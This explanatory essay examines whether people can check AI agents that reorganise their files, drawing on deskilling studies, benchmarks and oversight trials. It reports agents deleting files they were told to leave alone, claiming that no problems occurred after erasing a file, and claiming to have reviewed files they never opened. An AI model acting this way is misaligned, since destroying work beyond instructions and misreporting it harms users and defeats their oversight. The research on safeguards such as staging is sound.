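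Meanwhile, the accountants relearned the work. They could still open old client accounts in the program, and they used these and its Excel forms to work out how it had calculated the figures. They read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm held workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory, and had the accountants write down what they learned. By mid-2017, about two years after the program was withdrawn, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but this time it expected the teams to keep the knowledge themselves.

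The firm could recover because other people and documents still held the knowledge. The consultant could probably relearn how to price a job in much the same way. But no manual or training course covers which client a holding company belongs to, so the firm's recovery is better evidence that people can regain lost skills than that they can regain lost knowledge of particular files.

The accountants also had outsiders, the tax agency and the clients, who found the mismatches because they had their own reasons to read the balance sheets. The consultant has some protection of this kind. If she bills client A for a subcontractor who now works on client B's project, client A may well complain. But nobody outside her office is likely to look in the folder where the agent put the contract.

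### How much one firm can show

This is a rare account of what happened to office workers over years of delegation, but nobody measured the accountants' skills. The researchers relied on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. In the first round, three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets. They also wanted the automation back, so they had a reason to emphasize how hard the manual work was. Some of the difficulty may have come from the extra workload and the specialist's departure.

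The errors that surfaced were also the accountants' own, made after they no longer had the program. The interviews contain no example of the program making a mistake that the accountants missed. They probably would have missed one, since they weren't examining the reports, but the case doesn't test that directly. The case is better evidence that people can lose the ability to do the work than that they miss an automated system's errors.

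Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found the skill loss by chance during a broader study of automation and chose to investigate it because it had already happened, so the case can't show how common such loss is elsewhere. Their 2018 paper cites a study by Sayed that found no such loss among employees who used company-wide business software. It also describes evidence that people may replace knowledge of the task with knowledge of the system. Knowing the system would help the consultant guess where her agent tends to go wrong, but she couldn't use that knowledge to work out which project a subcontractor is on.

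### What people report when agents damage files

The accountants' program was so reliable that they had few errors to find. AI agents make more errors, and some users describe the damage in public. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 such reports about coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

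They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrations of a working attack. The other 83 described weaknesses not shown to have hurt anyone. The percentages below cover only the 207 incidents and attacks, and each row leaves out reports that lacked the information for that row.

| What the researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Changed files wrongly 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
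| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Whether the user could recover | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

People can report only the errors they know about, so the third row, in which most people noticed the harm immediately, doesn't show that users catch most errors. Suppose agents make 1,000 errors, and users notice 100 at once, 20 later and the other 880 never. If one in ten of the noticed errors leads to a public report, researchers will find 12 reports, and in 10 of them (83%) the user will have noticed at once. That is the same percentage as in the table, even though users in this example never noticed 88% of the errors.

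The 8% who never noticed are not a measure of how often people overlook ordinary mistakes. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved an agent secretly sending passwords or access keys to an attacker. YoloFS's *The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse*, a summary by the same researchers, labels them "designed-invisible". An attacker has a reason to hide the theft, but an agent that misfiles a contract leaves it visible in the wrong folder.

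The late discoveries are more informative. The researchers point out that users may not realize an agent has deleted code if the deletion also makes an error message disappear. Similarly, if the agent left an invoice out of the consultant's ledger because it couldn't match it to a payment, the totals would agree and the ledger would look better than before. She would notice the omission only if she remembered the invoice.

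The agents' reactions suggest that users often had to find the damage themselves. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately said that no problems had occurred. Smyth and colleagues similarly found that agents often claimed to have reviewed files they hadn't opened. But selection may also affect which of the agents' reactions to damage get reported, since a user whose agent admits a mistake and repairs it has less to complain about.

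People are also more likely to write about a permanent loss than about one they fixed in a minute, so 40% probably overestimates how often damaged files can't be fully recovered. Even so, the reports show that people who notice an error can't always recover the file. Some users had no backup of their personal documents, and others lost work they hadn't yet saved to a version history.

Most of these users were presumably programmers, who have a prompt reason to investigate when their code won't run. Errors would rarely stop the consultant's documents from working, so she might notice a smaller share of them immediately than the programmers did.

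### A professor's notes and 48,000 project files

Two incidents from late 2026 show that a person may need to know little about their files to discover a large loss. In early November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of his constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He later recovered the files through Dropbox.

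Baude seems to have learned of the loss from the agent. PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reports that he came back from lunch to a message in which Claude named the deleted syllabus and class notes. He therefore didn't have to remember the files or notice that they were missing.

If Claude had said nothing, Baude would probably have noticed quickly that the syllabus was gone, because it was for the term he was teaching. He might not have looked for the 2023 class notes until he next prepared the course, and by then he might have wondered whether he had moved them himself. The consultant's interview notes are more like the class notes than the syllabus, because they came from a finished project.

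The other incident took place in September. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that a developer told a Claude Code agent to change only a test copy of a project and leave the original alone. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds, along with the project's local version history. Nobody has independently verified the account.

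The cause was apparently a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder's contents appear in a second place. The agent mistook the original files for part of the copy.

Cross doesn't explain how the developer discovered the loss, but a person could notice that 48,000 files were gone without being familiar with any of them. A developer who remembered that the copy was linked to the original might have removed the link before starting the agent. Knowledge of the files could also have helped afterwards if there was no other backup, because someone would have had to work out what to rebuild.

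Both losses were sudden and large, which is probably why people heard about them. They show the value of keeping a backup that the agent can't change, since Baude could recover his files only because Dropbox had older versions. But neither man is known to have missed a problem because he had forgotten what was in his files, so the cases are poor evidence about whether delegation weakens people's knowledge of their files.

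### Errors inside documents that still look complete

An agent can also damage a document without deleting it. Laban and colleagues documented this kind of damage in detail by having models make 20 edits in pairs that should have cancelled out. Their benchmark used 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, cooking and music notation.

A program scored each final document out of 100, deducting points for changes in meaning but not in wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg would not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g would lower the score sharply. When the researchers report that a model corrupted a quarter of a document's content, they mean that the document's score fell by a quarter, not necessarily that a quarter of the words were wrong.

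| Model | Average score after 2 edits | Average score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o, an older model | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

A severe failure here is a pair of edits that lowers the document's score by at least 10 points. Such failures caused about 80% of the damage. The models often returned a document almost unchanged several times and then damaged a large part of it in one step.

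This pattern would make early checks misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a severe failure in the first pair of edits in only 6.5% of runs, but about a third of the other runs had one later. The consultant might reasonably stop checking her agent's work after the first few months, and the worst error could come after that.

The damage also changed as models improved, from mostly missing content with weaker models to mostly incorrect content with the best ones. The consultant can detect a dropped ledger entry by comparing the number of entries with the number of invoices, but that check won't catch a changed amount or client name. This supports the suspicion that better agents leave errors that are harder to recognize. However, the better models did far less damage overall, so the results are no argument for using a weaker one.

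Some of the harder conditions resemble a large tidying job. In an analysis of one model, GPT 5.2, the model did worse at splitting, merging or classifying content than at making small changes to the text. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Its average score was 71.5 with unrelated documents alongside the ones it had to edit, and 77.8 without them.

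However, much of what an agent does when it tidies files is safer than this, because it can move or rename a contract without rewriting the text. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out each changed document in full. Four models were also tested with tools for reading files, writing them and running code, but their results were slightly worse, with GPT 5.4 falling from 71.5 to 68.3. The consultant should worry more about converted spreadsheets and merged reports than about files that were only moved to another folder.

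Results also varied greatly between fields. The best model reached a score of 98, the researchers' standard for being ready to work on delegated tasks, in only 11 of the 52 fields. Most models met that standard for Python programs. Someone who has learned to trust an agent with code could be wrong to trust it equally with financial records.

Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, later published a note on how to read the results, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users got what they needed. It adds that the version with tools was much simpler than commercial agents, which can check their own work and use software made for a particular task. These caveats are reasonable, but Microsoft sells AI products for office work, and the note gives no figures for how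 much such safeguards help.

There don't seem to be published scores for the models that have replaced these. The newer models probably score higher, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4. It is uncertain whether the damage they still cause would also be harder to see.

The benchmark also involved no human reviewers. Someone who opened a corrupted ledger without the original would have to notice a wrong amount from memory or other records, and Laban and colleagues didn't test how often people can do this.

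## Trials of ways to keep checking effective

Some remedies for weak checking are meant to preserve the owner's knowledge of her files by having her do part of the work, or at least think about it. Others are meant to replace that knowledge with a clearer display, a list of changes or a way to undo them. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but they have rarely counted the errors people catch in their own files.

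### A reminder to file documents by hand

Google Drive saves new documents automatically, so their owners never have to name them or choose a folder. Bergman, Whittaker and Frishman thought this made documents harder to find later. For *Let's get personal*, they built an add-on that reminded people to name and file their documents if they tried to close one that had no proper name or wasn't in a folder. People could ignore the reminder.

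Thirty-four people took a test in which they searched for documents from their own lists of recent files, used the add-on for about three months, and then took a second test. The share of documents they had actively put in folders doubled. Frishman's *Impact of design that encourages keeping folders on retrieving files* reports that average search time fell from 30.5 to 23.8 seconds. People failed to find 11.5% of files before using the add-on and 9% afterwards, which Frishman does not consider a clear improvement. They failed to find only 1.5% of files in folders they had made themselves.

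That last figure has the same weakness as the earlier retrieval studies, because people chose which documents to file. The overall failure rate barely changed, and it is a better measure of the reminder's effect because it includes the documents people left loose. The study also had no comparison group, so practice with the test may explain some of the faster searching.

Frishman suggests that people find things more easily in their own folders because the categories are their own, choosing a folder makes them think about the document, and they may remember filing it. An agent that follows the consultant's existing scheme could keep the categories familiar. To get the other two benefits, she would have to file some documents herself, perhaps only the contracts.

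Google has since made it easier for people to organize files without thinking of the right folder themselves, though they can still stop a bad move. *Organize My Files in Drive now generally available* (2026) describes a feature in which Google's AI, Gemini, suggests where to move loose files. Users can open each file, change its destination or untick it, and then approve all the remaining moves at once. They must also confirm any change in who can open a file, since moving a file can change this. According to Google's *Let Gemini help you organize your files*, Gemini moves nothing without permission. Anthropic's *Organize files in Google Drive* describes a similar feature, in which Claude sorts the files and the user approves the changes.

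### Planning before the AI writes

In a trial published in October 2026, Kewenig and colleagues had 297 people write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day working week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client's company. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had to use a planning panel before the AI drafted the first brief. The panel had fields for the main message, the reader and the intended result, followed by choices about how to structure the analysis and which issues to cover. Nobody had the panel for the second brief.

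| | Used the panel for the first brief | Never used the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on the second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load during the first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Named the first brief's topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Named the second brief's topic three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The planners also wrote somewhat better briefs. An AI judge scored their first ones 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, and human raters found a difference of 0.44 points in a sample of 107 briefs. The planners kept a smaller advantage on the second brief, when they also gave the AI clearer instructions. But they rated the AI less helpful than the other group did. An employer who chose software based on which version staff liked would probably have dropped the planning panel.

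The memory results suggest that a little planning can help people remember work they mostly delegate. The extra 11 minutes could explain some of the difference for the first brief, but not for the second, on which both groups spent about the same time. However, the researchers asked only what each brief had been about, and accepted answers that mixed up the two briefs. Only 159 people returned for this test, and the data are consistent with the panel multiplying the odds of remembering the first topic by anything from 1.2 to 21.

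The trial had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show how much of the usual loss of memory the panel prevented. The researchers also didn't test whether planners noticed more mistakes in the AI's drafts.

A filing agent could begin with similar questions, such as which version of a report counts or how to treat companies that clients own. The second question might prompt the consultant to mention the holding company. But she would answer them only once for all 2,000 files, so she wouldn't learn from them where any particular contract went.

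### Feedback on asking for complete answers

Planning is meant to keep people involved in one piece of work. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested ways to protect a skill. They had 704 UK adults practise ten fraction arithmetic problems and then solve six more without help. One group never had AI. The others could use an assistant that gave hints unless they asked for the complete answer.

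Some of these people received feedback after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested what to notice in the next problems. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with hints or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Correct answers in the test without AI |
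|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with the points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer, and raised the odds of a correct answer in the final test by about half. It seems to have worked mainly by reducing repeat requests. After asking for one complete answer, people asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it. The points scheme made people use the assistant less, but had no clear effect on requests for complete answers or on test results.

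The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes the trial more convincing, but its main results are borderline. The data are also consistent with feedback having no effect on requests for complete answers and very slightly lowering test scores. There was also little harm to prevent, since people with the plain assistant did not score significantly worse than people with no AI. Even if the effect is real, feedback only raised scores to about the level of the group without AI.

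This kind of feedback would suit the consultant's fee spreadsheet best. If the agent showed her that it had priced all of her last eight proposals, she might decide to price the next one herself. That could help her stay skilled at judging fees, though it wouldn't remind her who owns a holding company. The feedback is at least specific, like the warnings that made people more careful with altered word lists.

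### Clearer displays of what an agent did

A good display might help people work out whether a result is right when they can't remember what it should be. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. On another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping basket that held only two.

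The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished work. People had to decide whether the agent's answer was right, and two of the three answers shown with each summary were wrong.

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
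| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist looks best, but the researchers used different questions for each summary, so the checklist's questions may have been easier. The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more informative. Many said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a sensible filing plan could reassure the consultant in the same way.

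In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full display and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 35 correct judgments out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary version to 37 (77.1%) with the new one.

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that this small gain came from two right answers that they accepted with the new display but rejected with the ordinary display. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

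One reason may be that the display relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, people saw a green tick beside that requirement. Participants could also do the task themselves in a browser, which may have made the difference between the two displays smaller than it would be for someone in a hurry. With only 12 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement.

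The list of assumptions still seems useful for files. If the agent noted that it had assigned the contract to client A because the addresses matched, the consultant could go straight to that one doubtful contract among 2,000 files. She could then correct it if she remembered who owned the holding company. But the agent would first have to recognize that it was making an assumption.

### Holding changes until someone accepts them

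Staging means holding an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that does this. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, while the original files stay as they were. After each command, the agent sees which files it has created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user sees a list of all the changes and accepts or discards them; the agent cannot accept them itself.

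The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a tool meant to check code for mistakes deleted some of it. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other.

In the remaining three tasks with YoloFS, the agent detected the changes but treated them as part of the task. One command copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the other two overwrote settings. Because YoloFS had staged these changes, a user could still have rejected them.

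No people reviewed anything in this test. A program played the user, answering permission requests by a fixed rule, and then checked the state of the files. The test shows that the originals stayed safe until the changes were accepted, but not that a person would have rejected the harmful changes. That mattered in three tasks, where the damage looked like normal work. A misfiled contract would also look normal in a job that consists of moving files, and the automated check that blocked 89% of dangerous commands isn't meant to stop it.

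The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so any list of changes was short. A large tidying job might leave the consultant with a list of 2,000 moves. Staging would let her take a week to review them without risking the originals. But once she accepted them all, she would need a separate backup to recover anything she had missed.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. That would free some of the consultant's attention, but they would not necessarily use it for the final review. In Yan's experiment, people who answered fewer prompts were not noticeably more careful with the ones that remained.

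### Checking a sample of 2,000 files

The consultant can start by comparing a list of every file's location and hash from before the agent's work with one from afterwards, which doesn't rely on memory. If a hash from the first list is missing from the second, the agent has changed or deleted that file. If the agent deleted only a spare copy, the same hash will still appear at another location in the second list.

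The deleted interview notes would therefore show up even if she had forgotten them, but the misfiled contract would look like any other move. She could look for errors like that by opening a random sample of files.

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 files are wrong. The chance that a sample of *n* files includes at least one of them is:

1 − C(1980, *n*) / C(2000, *n*)

Here C(1980, *n*) is the number of samples she could draw from the 1,980 correct files, and C(2000, *n*) is the number she could draw from all 2,000. In a sample of 100, each wrong file has a 5% chance of being included, so the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance of including at least one is about 64%. For a sample of 300, the chance of including at least one is about 96%. At 30 seconds a file, checking 100 files takes 50 minutes and checking 300 takes two and a half hours.

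Including an error is not the same as finding it. The consultant also has to recognize it, with the probability that the formula for missed errors calls *k*. If *k* is the same for every error, her chances of finding at least one are:

| Chance of recognizing an error (*k*) | Sample of 100 files | Sample of 300 files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 46% |

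Someone who recognizes one error in five is less likely to find a problem by checking 300 files than someone who recognizes every error and checks 100. More checking can make up for some lost knowledge, but when little knowledge remains, it takes far more checking to do so.

When the consultant finds nothing wrong in a sample, it is also unclear whether the agent did well or she missed its mistakes. An assistant could help settle this by secretly moving ten of the sampled files to the wrong folders before she checks them, then counting how many she notices. If she notices only four, she has reason to doubt her verdict on the rest. The assistant would need a list of the ten to put them back.

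Sampling is better for deciding whether to trust the whole job than for repairing it. On average, a sample of 100 contains one of the 20 wrong files and a sample of 300 contains three, so most of the errors remain. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single serious mistake, such as a misfiled contract, which has a 5% chance of being in the smaller sample and a 15% chance of being in the larger one.

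If the consultant has 80 contracts, she could open all of them in 40 minutes. By comparing the names in them with a list of her clients and the companies they own, she or an assistant could recognize the misfiled contract without remembering the holding company. But someone has to keep such a list up to date. If she last updated a similar list of subcontractors and their projects in February, checking March's invoices against it would confirm the charge to client A.
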